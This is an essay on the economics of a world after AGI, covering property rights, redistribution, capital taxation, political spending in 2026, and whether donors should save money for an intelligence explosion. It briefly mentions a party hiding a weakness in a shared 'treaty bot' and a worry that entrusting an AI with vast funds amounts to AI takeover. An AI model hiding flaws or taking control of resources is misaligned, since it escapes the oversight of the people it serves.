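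An AI that both parties trusted could help enforce an agreement. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", which the parties would build together for this purpose. But he notes that one side might hide a weakness in the design, and that the less sophisticated side might be unable to inspect it. A person dealing with a superintelligence would always be the less sophisticated side.

People also sell valuable things too cheaply when they don't understand them. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* cites Russia after the Soviet Union broke up, where the government gave ordinary people vouchers for shares in state companies. Most sold them for little, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. The critique proposes giving everyone a share of outer space that they can never sell, borrow against or lease out for long periods. This would prevent the worst sales, but it would also prevent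 good ones, such as an altruist buying distant stars from people who have no use for them.

A ban on sales also doesn't help an owner who can't prove what she owns. Another writer on saving for AGI argued that savers today rely on investments that tend to grow, knowing enough to buy and hold them, and being able to defend their claims. Powerful AI would probably make investments grow faster, and buying and holding would remain easy. But claims would become harder to defend if anyone could easily fake documents, voices and video. Suppose a woman's fund has told her every month that she has $10 million, and one day it says she has no money there. She has her statements, but the fund can produce equally convincing records showing that she sold everything years ago. Even if the state is still strong and the judge is honest, she may lose because the judge can't tell which records are real.

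Honest institutions could prevent much of this. Registrars and auditors can keep independent copies of ownership records, and digital signatures make those copies hard to alter unnoticed. The same writer imagined a news service that carved its reports in stone and shipped them to subscribers, to show that reliable information could survive even if nobody could trust anything digital. But a forger could copy the service and ship stones with slightly different reports. Small savers would be especially exposed because they would rely on others to keep, check and explain the records, and finding out whether those people had cheated them might cost more than their savings.

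## Whether governments would redistribute the capital

A state strong enough to make a company pay its shareholders can also tax those shareholders. Suppose AI systems obey the law, machines do nearly all the work, and a few thousand people own most of the machines. Everyone else would live on whatever the law gave them. In a democracy they would have nearly all the votes, so they could in principle vote themselves as much of the owners' income as they liked. Laine accepted that governments might pay people enough to live on, but he doubted that they would do much about inequality, and he worried about how long they would go on caring about their citizens at all.

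### Why states look after people

Laine gave three reasons why governments have treated people better over the past few centuries. Enlightenment ideas gave individuals more moral weight. Richer countries could afford help that would have bankrupted a pre-industrial kingdom. And since the Industrial Revolution, states have needed skilled workers, prosperous customers and scientists with some freedom to think in order to be strong. A feudal lord could do well by taking grain from illiterate peasants and spending it on wars, but a modern government that treated its workforce this way would soon fall behind its neighbours.

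AI would make help even cheaper. Nobody knows how it would change moral ideas, but it would remove the third reason. Suppose a government has $10 billion and wants to be stronger than its rival in ten years. Today, universities might be the best use of the money. If AI did the research and ran the factories, data centres would be a better use, and the government would fund universities only if it cared about the students.

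People would also lose their means of forcing a government to listen. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an earlier essay with much the same argument, observes that workers gain nothing by striking if nobody wants their labour. Robots would not refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers sometimes do. The essay imagines 10,000 people who own all the AI and robots and trade only with one another, leaving everyone else dependent on their kindness.

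Laine thought democracy was the best protection, because people keep their votes whether or not they produce anything. But by his figures, only about 13% of people live in a liberal democracy, and 27% live in closed autocracies. He also feared that generous states would lose out to ruthless ones. In the earlier example of an economy run by machines, a country that reinvests half of its output grows 5% a year, and one that reinvests 70% grows 11%. If their economies start at the same size, the second country's is three times as large after 20 years, so it can buy a much larger army.

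### People who already do not work

Almost every rich country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, take this as a sign that arguments like Laine's may be too fatalistic. Such payments can last even if the recipients have no leverage. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, courts funded by the others' taxes make him pay, and each of the others pays because the same would happen to her if she cheated.

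Pensions are weaker evidence than they seem. Most workers expect to retire, so a worker who votes for pensions is partly voting for her own. Disability benefits insure workers in a similar way. Rich countries also support people who could never work, which is a better precedent, but they do so while most other adults have jobs and pay taxes.

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier in some ways, as long as democracy lasts. Today a surgeon taxed at 90% might retire early, and her patients would suffer. If robots did the surgery, taxing their owners at 90% would not deprive anyone of an operation. Voters may also become less tolerant of the rich. Piketty observed that people consider income from capital, especially inherited capital, less fair than income from work. Someone who accepts a founder's fortune because she built a useful company may not accept the fortune of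 an heir whose AI does everything for him.

Taxes would discourage saving, and that would do more damage than it does now. In the machine economy described earlier, growth would fall from 5% a year to 2% if a tax led people to reinvest 40% of output instead of 50%. Trammell and Patel describe one tax that avoids this, a flat tax on spending whose revenue the government divides equally among everyone. It takes the same fraction whether people spend now or later, so it gives them no reason to save less. But it would not stop the thriftiest owners from gradually acquiring everything.

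### War, plague and inequality

Laine also relied on *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel's survey of inequality from prehistory to the present. Scheidel concluded that large falls in inequality had come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from peaceful reform. Laine expected countries and companies to compete so hard for investment after AGI that redistribution would be a low priority.

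Other scholars doubt that disasters explain so much of the fall in inequality. The economic historian Guido Alfani found that inequality fell in Italy after the Black Death but not after the severe plague of 1630, by which time rich families had better legal means of keeping their estates together. Bas van Bavel and Marten Scheffer argued in 2021 that disasters had often left inequality unchanged or made it worse, and that much depended on how well ordinary people were organised. Sweden is also hard to explain by disasters, because it became one of the world's most equal countries although it stayed out of both world wars. Scheidel replies that the wars put pressure on Sweden too.

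With AI, disasters would probably do less to reduce inequality. The Black Death raised wages because it left so few workers. If machines did the work, a plague would not reduce the supply of labour, so nobody would need to pay the survivors more. Governments taxed the rich heavily in the world wars partly because they were conscripting everyone else, and a government with a robot army would not have that reason. A robot army could also put down a revolution. Only state collapse would still ruin the rich as it used to, because they rely on the state to enforce their claims.

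The critics' alternative isn't much more reassuring, because guilds and unions got much of their strength from their members' work. But poor people couldn't vote for most of the history Scheidel covered, so we can infer little from it about what a population with full voting rights would do if nearly everyone lost their wages within a few years. Laine allowed that a new political movement might grow quickly in those conditions, since people without jobs would have plenty of time for politics.

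### Taxing capital that can leave

Capital is hard to tax because it moves more easily than people. A nurse who wants to escape her country's income tax has to leave her home and friends, while an investor can stay where she is and build her next factory abroad. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments tax income from capital at lower rates than wages.

An investor can shift her capital to a low-tax country without shipping any machines. Suppose she owns $1 million of equipment in each of two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. She can leave her existing equipment in place and invest all her profits in the other country. Trammell and Patel estimate that if she earns 5% a year, she will have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after around a decade. If she earns 100% a year, this takes no more than a year. A tax that would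 work for a decade today might work for only a few months after full automation.

The example assumes that the old machines last. If they wear out and she replaces them only in the low-tax country, she can move her capital there much faster. The table shows how long she takes to have twice as much there if she reinvests the whole return, after subtracting wear.

| Return | Machines last | 10% wear out each year | 30% wear out each year |
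|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 8.3 years | 2.6 years | 1 year |
| 30% a year | 1.5 years | 1.1 years | 8 months |
| 100% a year | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |

Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the graphics chips used to run AI lose 30% of their value a year. An owner of such chips could therefore move most of her business within about a year, even at today's ordinary returns.

She would also have more places to go. A factory today needs trained workers nearby, but a robot factory could operate in an almost empty country, and perhaps eventually at sea or in space, where no government has the right to tax it.

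Governments could prevent this if they all agreed to tax capital, and they have had some success against tax havens. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its long tradition of bank secrecy. But Switzerland's economy is small, and Trammell and Patel fear that after full automation, a haven that attracted most new investment could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. AI might help governments catch cheats and make credible threats, though Trammell and Patel call this a tenuous hope.

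Land and minerals can't move abroad, so governments could tax them without losing them. But nobody will own land that costs more in tax than it earns, so the tax is limited to what these resources bring in, which is only about 5% of world income. That is far too little to stop inequality from growing, but it might be enough to keep people comfortable. If world income is $120 trillion a year, 5% of it is $750 a year for each of 8 billion people. If the economy grew a hundredfold and the share stayed the same, each person would get $75,000. Countries would still have to share the money across borders, and few governments have shown much interest in doing that on such a scale.

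Trammell and Patel also favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones. People care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will spend themselves, and around half of what they leave is money they had kept in case they lived longer. An inheritance tax would therefore discourage saving less than other taxes on capital, though it would raise nothing from owners who never died.

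### Cash, shares or a switch

A government that managed to collect the money could hand out cash or give people some control over the machines. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control each gives.

| Scheme | What a citizen receives | What she controls |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash | Her vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A dividend from shares the state owns | Her vote for politicians who also act as shareholders |
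| Universal basic capital | Shares of her own | Her own shareholder vote |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Productive machines of her own | A device that can redirect, stop or destroy them |

The difference would matter if, for example, a robot company moved all its factories abroad. A government that paid a basic income by taxing the company would lose the revenue and might have to cut the payments. A sovereign wealth fund would still collect dividends, and so would citizens who owned shares directly. Direct owners would also be safer if a new government wanted to stop supporting them, although it could still try to confiscate the shares.

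Giving citizens more formal control may not give them more influence. A state fund that owned 20% of a company and voted as one shareholder could probably influence it more than 50 million citizens who held shares themselves but never read the annual report. The use of the money also varies. Alaska's state fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps pay for public services.

People who wanted shares could buy them with their basic income, so it isn't obvious why the state should make that choice for them. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons. Some people might save too little because they were used to living on wages. A state fund could buy into private companies that small savers can't reach. And widespread ownership might protect everyone by keeping a few people from getting rich enough to dominate the rest. But citizens might sell their shares too cheaply, as Russians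 did with their vouchers, unless the government restricted sales.

Kill switches are meant to replace strikes. If robots did all the work, their owners could stop production by switching them off, as workers now can by staying at home. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and that devices for destroying vital infrastructure would be extremely dangerous if done badly. Similarly, *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that shares are "just pieces of paper" if a handful of people control the AI, and suggests giving every citizen part of a cryptographic key that the AI needs to carry out an order. No one person should be able to freeze the country, but millions acting together should have real power. In a country of 100 million, letting any 10 million stop the system would do both, provided nobody could secretly change the rule.

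Trammell and Patel argue more generally that the ability to destroy things can give people power even if production no longer needs them. They compare this to exercise. Physical work used to keep people fit, and when it disappeared, the sensible response was to go to the gym. But a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author objected in the comments that the essay's example, biological weapons, threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. A government that feared its citizens would also have a reason to keep fewer of them, or to lock them up safely. Kill switches largely answer the first objection, because they act on the machines. The second still applies, since a government that could remove the switches would want to. People would have to install them while governments still needed human cooperation, which is also when Laine thought people should secure whatever guarantees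 they could.

### A limit written into a contract

OpenAI tried to limit the concentration of wealth without waiting for a government. Under its original cap on profits, a first-round investor whose $10 million stake grew to $50 billion would have kept $1 billion.

In 2023, before OpenAI abandoned the limit, The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, it would have reached about 9,500 times the original investment by 2050, and the same investor could have kept the whole $50 billion.

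Sam Altman explained the change to ordinary shares by saying that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many successful AI companies. Competition may well reduce each company's profits, but then few investors would have reached the cap, and they would have had little reason to want it removed. The cap was most likely to limit investors' returns if one company dominated, which was the situation it was designed for.

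A private promise of this kind is weak because the people who would benefit from it aren't parties to the contract. OpenAI and its investors could agree on new terms without a vote from the rest of humanity, so even here the public depended on the government. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have blocked the restructuring, and OpenAI kept its nonprofit formally in control after talks with them.

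### What political money bought in 2026

Owners of capital can also spend it to persuade voters and politicians not to redistribute it. In the November 2026 US elections, AI companies and their investors had little success getting their preferred candidates into Congress, but billionaires in California stopped a tax.

Much of the money went through super PACs, groups that can spend as much as they like on an election if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network that wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Anthropic gave a lot of money to a rival network, Public First, which wanted stronger safeguards.

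According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races and lost all of them. In South Carolina it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline". In a New York primary, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but Leading the Future gained little because the winner also campaigned on AI safety.

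The cryptocurrency industry did no better, spending $64 million in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that in the twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election, crypto and AI groups together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. The main crypto network still claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

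These results don't show that political money is useless. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of spending from that of the wider swing. Public First's results suggest that the swing mattered more, since the Democrats it backed won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost. Money can also influence politicians without changing an election result. White argues that the crypto industry got much of its leverage in Congress from politicians' fear of its spending, and a senator who votes its way to avoid a hostile campaign isn't counted in a tally of wins and losses. These contests were also mostly about regulation, so they are only indirect evidence about redistribution.

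California tested this more directly with Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of the state's billionaires, mostly to pay for healthcare. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2% after billionaires spent $378 million against it, according to Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. The union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, so opponents spent about $1 for every $265 they stood to lose. At that ratio, the spending would have been worthwhile for them even if it had only slightly improved their chances of winning.

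Opponents of the tax had advantages besides money. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed it from early on, and opponents warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax. This is capital flight on a small scale, and moving to Nevada is much easier than moving to another country. But supporters had a tenth as much money as opponents to answer the warning that billionaires would leave.

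Voters were friendlier to taxes on high incomes, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). They upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million in Washington, adopted higher rates for the rich in Colorado, and extended a tax increase on high earners in California itself. Campaigns spent far less on the Washington and Colorado measures, so rich people may have been less willing to fight income taxes. Voters may also find it fairer to tax income than wealth.

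An income tax would miss much of the wealth that matters after full automation. Suppose a company worth $1 billion reinvests all its profits and grows to $1.3 billion. Its owner has received no dividends and sold no shares, so she would owe no ordinary income tax on the gain, while a 5% wealth tax would collect $65 million.

California has now made that kind of wealth harder to tax. Billionaires put Proposition 42 on the ballot to counter the first measure, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). The proposition passed narrowly and bans future state taxes on financial assets. The legislature can't override it, so the union, which plans to try again in 2028, would also have to persuade voters to undo the ban.

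## Whether donors should spend before AGI or save for it

Donors have to decide what to do with this year's money before anyone knows how taxes, property rights or capital's share of income will turn out. They should save it if it will do much more good after AGI, and spend it now if it will do little or none by then.

The argument for saving is older than the AI boom. Trammell has long studied "patient philanthropy", which 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* illustrates with $1,000 left in the stock market, where at 5% a year it grows to about $17 million in 200 years. In the AI version, the growth takes only a few years, so the donor may still be alive to spend the money.

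### The case for waiting

In July 2026 the philosopher Will MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Tom Davidson discussed unfinished research in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. They argued that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, the period of very fast progress when AI systems do AI research, rather than before it. They thought investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times, because markets don't seem to expect transformative AI. They also argued that donors shouldn't treat AGI as a deadline.

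Large donors today often run out of good people to fund before they run out of money. AI workers would remove this shortage, much as Laine expected them to do for companies. MacAskill and Davidson suggested putting such workers on biodefence, information security and research into how AI models work internally. They also mentioned neglected "armchair" subjects such as population ethics, which need no laboratory.

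They also expected some "crazy philanthropic bargains". When thinking becomes cheap, relative prices change, and large institutions are slow to adapt. Suppose AI cuts the cost of designing a vaccine from $50 million to $50,000, but health ministries fix their budgets two years ahead. A quick donor could pay to design hundreds of vaccines that nobody else has thought of ordering, until the ministries catch up two years later.

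MacAskill and Davidson had several doubts about their own case. Other donors' new money might crowd out the saver's, spending too much at once might attract grifters, and a richer world might offer fewer good things to fund. Donors might also change their minds. Someone who means to give everything away at 30 may want to spend it on themselves at 40. One safeguard is to hand the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. This would protect the money from the donor's change of heart, but the donor couldn't take it back if the foundation spent it badly. MacAskill returned to this idea with Mia Taylor in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026), which suggests that wealthy donors consider letting others do much of their giving.

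The most serious of MacAskill's worries seems to be that charities may learn to spend large sums well only through successive real-world trials, and that even a great deal of AI thinking may not speed this up. If a programme takes a year to show results, a donor who starts in 2026 will have seen four rounds of results by 2030, while a donor who waits until then will have far more money but won't know which programmes work.

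### The reply from Manifund

In August 2026 Manifund, an organisation that directs donations to charitable projects, published a reply titled *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to the reply, MacAskill had estimated in an unpublished draft that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thought 30% to 50% was better. A donor with $1 billion would give $50 million under MacAskill's estimate and $300 million to $500 million under Manifund's. Manifund has an interest in the answer because it would like to distribute some of this money itself, but its arguments are still worth considering.

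Manifund's first argument was that other donors' money would grow just as fast. People who expect AI to transform the world and plan to give later mostly own AI shares already, often ones they can't easily sell yet. In Manifund's example, a donor could provide half of all the funding this year by giving $1 billion. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion. Her $10 billion will then be 1% of the annual total. If impact is proportional to share of the funding, waiting will have reduced hers by 98%.

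A lot of new money seems to be coming to philanthropy. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At a valuation of $965 billion, the company's pledge is worth about $48 billion. Olson (2026) writes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organisations. AI founders have promised hundreds of billions of dollars, according to an Economist article published in Albanian by Shqipmedia as *Bumi i IA-së në Silicon Valley po ndryshon filantropinë amerikane* (2026). As a result, according to the article, the cost of saving one more child from disease or hunger, now about $5,000, may rise.

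Manifund's $100 billion a year still looks high for the near future. A foundation with $48 billion that spent 5% a year would pay out only $2.4 billion. The causes in dispute will also get only part of the money. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, puts the total for effective altruism, the movement where much of this debate takes place, in the tens of billions. But if the new donors all took MacAskill's advice, money would be scarce now and plentiful during the intelligence explosion, so any one of them could do better by spending early.

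Manifund's second argument was that organisations need time. A new charity has to work out what to do and earn people's trust, and donors need practice too. Some projects are slow for physical reasons. A reader of the reply gave two examples, growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He wanted both well before AGI because he expected the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to rise as it approached. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that many preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. For a donor who believes those forecasts, it is already too late to start some projects, but that is not a good reason to delay the others.

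MacAskill accepts part of this. He divided a donor's options into ordinary giving, investing, and spending now on things that make later giving faster and more effective, and he thought the last would often look best. Manifund replied that ordinary giving does much the same thing, since almost any grant builds an organisation and teaches people something. So the gap between 5% and 50% comes partly from a disagreement about how many good projects exist today. MacAskill thought these projects might absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund pointed out that the 2026 American elections would cost $20 billion, and that having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. A donor could spend a lot quickly on elections, but most of the money that AI companies and their investors then spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

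Manifund also worried that by the time MacAskill wanted to spend, people might have lost their influence. He had suggested that a donor could let "some aligned AI" run her foundation. Manifund thought that giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment amounted to letting AI take over. This is a good objection to saving for alignment research, because the donor shouldn't trust an AI with the money unless it is already reliably aligned with her aims, and by then much of the problem is solved. The objection is weaker if she wants AI workers to design vaccines.

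### The harsher reply, and why MacAskill disagrees

Carol N (2026) posted Manifund's reply on a forum for effective altruists, where a reader quoted Zvi calling MacAskill's position "bonkers". Zvi argued that by the time the savings had grown, people would be dead, would have lost, or would be winning, with plenty of funding and no decisive moments left. He also disliked investing in AI to raise the money, because it might speed up the problem the donor wanted to solve. He did not object to saving for personal use or to hedging against different futures.

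Carol N explained that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it survives, will on average achieve 10% of what it could. The expected value is then 9% of the best possible future. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, while raising the average achievement to 20% would raise it to 18%. On these invented numbers, a donor should care much more about what survivors do with the future than about survival. It may be easier to see how to influence what they do once the intelligence explosion has begun.

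A donor who waits might have the clearest view only after people have made some of the important choices. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, describes a century of technological progress within a few years, with a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. People might have to decide who may claim resources in space, or how to treat digital minds that can suffer. A donor who had funded no work on either question would have the money for a thousand AI advisers, but probably no trusted organisation to act on their advice. MacAskill's view of what matters therefore supports both saving money for the intelligence explosion and spending a good deal beforehand.

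### A break-even rule

A simple rule shows what a saver has to believe. Count a dollar that she gives today as doing one unit of good. If she saves it, it grows to *R* dollars. There is a chance *p* that the money becomes useless, perhaps because everyone is dead, because nobody honours her claims, or because there is nothing left to fund. If it stays useful, each later dollar does *E* times as much good as a dollar does now. Waiting is better if

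R × (1 − p) × E > 1

Suppose a donor's savings would grow tenfold but have an even chance of becoming useless. Saving then does more expected good than spending now only if *E*, the good a dollar does later if money is still useful, relative to a dollar now, is above 0.2. If other people's giving also grows tenfold and this cuts the value of each dollar to a tenth, *E* is 0.1. Saving would do half as much expected good as spending now, so the donor should spend now.

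A larger return doesn't necessarily help her. If her investments grow a hundredfold, *E* only has to be above 0.02. But if other donors own the same shares, their giving grows a hundredfold too, *E* falls to 0.01, and the left side is 0.5 again. As long as a dollar's value falls in proportion to the growth in total giving, her return and everyone else's cancel out. She gains from waiting only if her investments outperform other donors' or if a dollar's value falls more slowly than total giving grows.

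The faster good opportunities run out, the faster the value falls. The table uses the same tenfold return and 50% chance of losing everything, and assumes that AI workers let each dollar buy ten times as much work. It shows the left side of the rule for a donor who is small compared with the total, so a figure above 1 favours waiting. The 500-fold column is Manifund's example, in which total giving rises from $2 billion to $1 trillion a year.

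| How the good done grows with the work donors fund | Giving grows tenfold | Giving grows 500-fold |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the work | 50 | 50 |
| With the square root of the work | 5 | 0.7 |
| With the logarithm of the work | 0.5 | 0.01 |

In the bottom row, every doubling of the work adds the same amount of good. Cheap AI workers then don't make an extra dollar more valuable, because they help all the other donors just as much, and the best opportunities get used up sooner. Preventing one particular catastrophe may be like this, or worse, since people can prevent it only once. Curing a long list of separate diseases may be closer to the top row for a while, and so may scope-sensitive goals.

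Manifund's argument is therefore strong for AI safety, where a few donors provide much of the money today and many newly rich people want to help. It is weaker for causes that the new donors are likely to ignore. A donor who cares about wild animals, for example, may find her cause as short of money in 2035 as it is now, and AI labor could make every dollar she saved more useful.

### Giving it all away before the singularity

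MacAskill and Davidson thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors. They are probably right, because someone who gives $5,000 a year doesn't run into the hiring bottleneck. She can give to a project that already has good staff and needs a little more money.

Many small donors had reached the same conclusion on their own. In a post on the EA Forum Podcast (2026), Jeff Kaufman wrote that he was giving a larger fraction of his income than when he had worked at a big technology company. He thought that money spent now could build organisations able to use the coming wealth well, and that there was little time to influence how transformative AI turned out. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) described the choice from the position of a biologist with no way into AI safety. If superintelligence went horribly, the biologist would not be around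 to help anyone in 2040, and if it went wonderfully, nobody would badly need the help. Either outcome was a reason to give to global health soon.

One reader replied that outcomes in between were possible. AI might take nearly all jobs and leave billions of people without income or savings, just when invested money was earning its highest returns. Animals might still need help even in a world that was wonderful for people. Another reader thought this was too specific a future to save for. He expected donors to have the most influence during a transition period, when AI was changing everything but people could still affect the result. By then it would be clearer what mattered, though other people would also have noticed what mattered.

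In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Michael Dickens (2026) worked out a giving rate for a donor who doesn't know when money will stop mattering. He had put much of his large earnings from a technology company into a donor-advised fund, which can pay out only to charities. He assumed that his money would be worthless after "the singularity", and that if he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then. Early gifts can have effects that compound, while later gifts benefit from better information, and he wasn't sure which mattered more.

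If the singularity were five years away, he would give 20% of his starting wealth a year, and if it were ten years away, 10%. If both were equally likely, he would apply each plan to half the money. That comes to 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. For any set of possible dates, the rule is

share of starting wealth to give in year T = sum of q(t)/t over all years t from T onwards

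where q(t) is the probability that the singularity comes in year t.

Dickens assumed a median of seven years until the singularity and tried two probability distributions for its date. In one, the singularity was as likely to arrive in under 3.5 years as in over 14. The other ruled out the first three years but gave more weight to very late dates. Both led to giving about 20% of starting wealth in the first year and less each year after. He advised redoing the calculation before every donation, since each year without a singularity changes the odds. A donor who started in 2026 and kept to the original schedule would have given away roughly half her money by the end of 2029, which is about the top of Manifund's range.

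The result depends heavily on the expected date of AGI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Under Dickens's rule, Kokotajlo should give much faster than Erdil. But the rule also assumes that no money keeps its value afterwards. In the break-even formula, that means *p* is 1, so no return is high enough to justify waiting. Someone who thinks the money has a 30% chance of staying useful could keep a few investments for that case and spend the rest on roughly Dickens's schedule.

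Dickens also left out investment returns. He generally expects about 5% a year after inflation, which would hardly change his answer. But one reader thought it reasonable to expect 50% to 100% a year from well-chosen AI investments, and returns that high would change the answer a great deal.

### Whether markets expect transformative AI

Returns that high are available only if most investors don't yet expect what the donor expects. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a way to check this in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), using long-term interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. So do people who expect to be dead. Either way, interest rates should rise long before the AI arrives. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation, with a term added for the risk of extinction, is

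r = ρ + θg + m

Here ρ is how impatient people are, g is how fast their consumption grows, θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer, and m is the yearly chance that everyone dies. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, g is 2% and m is zero, the interest rate is 3%. If people expected their consumption to grow 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. If they expected 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, the rate would be 8%.

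Long-term interest rates in early 2023 were so low that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded markets didn't expect transformative AI, aligned or unaligned, within the next thirty years. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined American bond yields around the major AI releases of 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. If investors had taken each new model as a sign of explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen.

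This is fairly good evidence that bond investors weren't expecting an imminent transformation in those years, but the formula treats everyone as one average person. If investors expected a few owners to collect nearly all the gains while most people lost their jobs, worried workers might save more, which could lower interest rates even though a transformation was coming.

AI share prices are high, but not high enough to show that investors expect AI companies to own most of the world. If total wealth is $500 trillion, Anthropic's valuation is about 0.2% of it. The reader who disagreed with Dickens about returns guessed that AI, robotics, chips and their suppliers make up about 3% of all capital today and would become the vast majority of it after an intelligence explosion. He concluded that anyone who owned shares across these industries would make about 30 times their money. But an industry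 can grow 30-fold while its current shareholders make less than that, because new shares dilute their stake.

The reader also relied on the past results of hedge funds that bet on AI. Dickens answered that shares with unusually good returns over three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards, and that everyone else can see the good results too. One of the funds the reader named, Aschenbrenner's, lost 65% in one quarter and would have to rise 186% to recover.

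A commenter on Manifund's reply made a similar point, suggesting that anyone who could reliably earn such returns should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. He owned as many AI investments as he could, but objected to assuming donors could know in advance that they would succeed. Someone from Manifund replied that even if those investments did very well, total giving would grow much more. If both are right, a large donor who waits is taking a big risk for a return that other donors would share.

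Markets could be wrong, as MacAskill and Davidson believe. But if they are right that transformative AI is decades away, a donor who waits until 2030 will probably earn a total return of about 20%, not ten times her money, and charities will have gone without that money in the meantime. Waiting will give her a large advantage only if markets are wrong about AI and most other donors in her field have made the same mistake.

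### Saving for oneself

Ordinary savers face a similar decision, but they want security rather than influence. Some people who expect AGI soon see no point in a pension, while others are saving more than ever. A rule of thumb between these two approaches is for workers to multiply the amount they would otherwise save by their estimate of the probability that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time they retire. Someone who would normally save $10,000 a year and puts that probability at 40% would save $4,000.

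The rule treats savings as useless if AI does arrive, and the argument against personal saving is similar. Savings help a person after AGI only if people survive, the law still protects her property, and neither the government nor general abundance would meet her needs anyway. If she gives these conditions a 70%, a 50% and a 20% chance, each assuming the ones before it, she would need the money in 7% of futures. Someone with broader aims has even more reason not to save, since spending a thousand dollars to slightly lower the risk of catastrophe may do more good than saving it for a comfortable old age.

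But a 7% chance of being destitute is serious. People insure their houses against much less likely fires. That risk is a good reason to save a moderate amount, but not to pursue a fortune, because in those futures a small investment might grow quickly and machine-made goods would probably be cheap. She also has a more immediate reason to save, since she could lose her job to AI years before anyone started sending her a basic income. For that, she needs enough easily accessible money to live on while she looks for other work.

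A saver's choice of assets could matter as much as how much she saves. If interest rates rose as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish would expect, long-term bonds would do badly. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses about 76% of its value if the yearly interest rate goes from 2% to 7%. AI shares might do very well in the same period, but if the boom collapsed, they could fall just as her employer was cutting jobs. A broad mix of shares and some cash would give up the chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy, but that chance was never a good reason for most savers to save.
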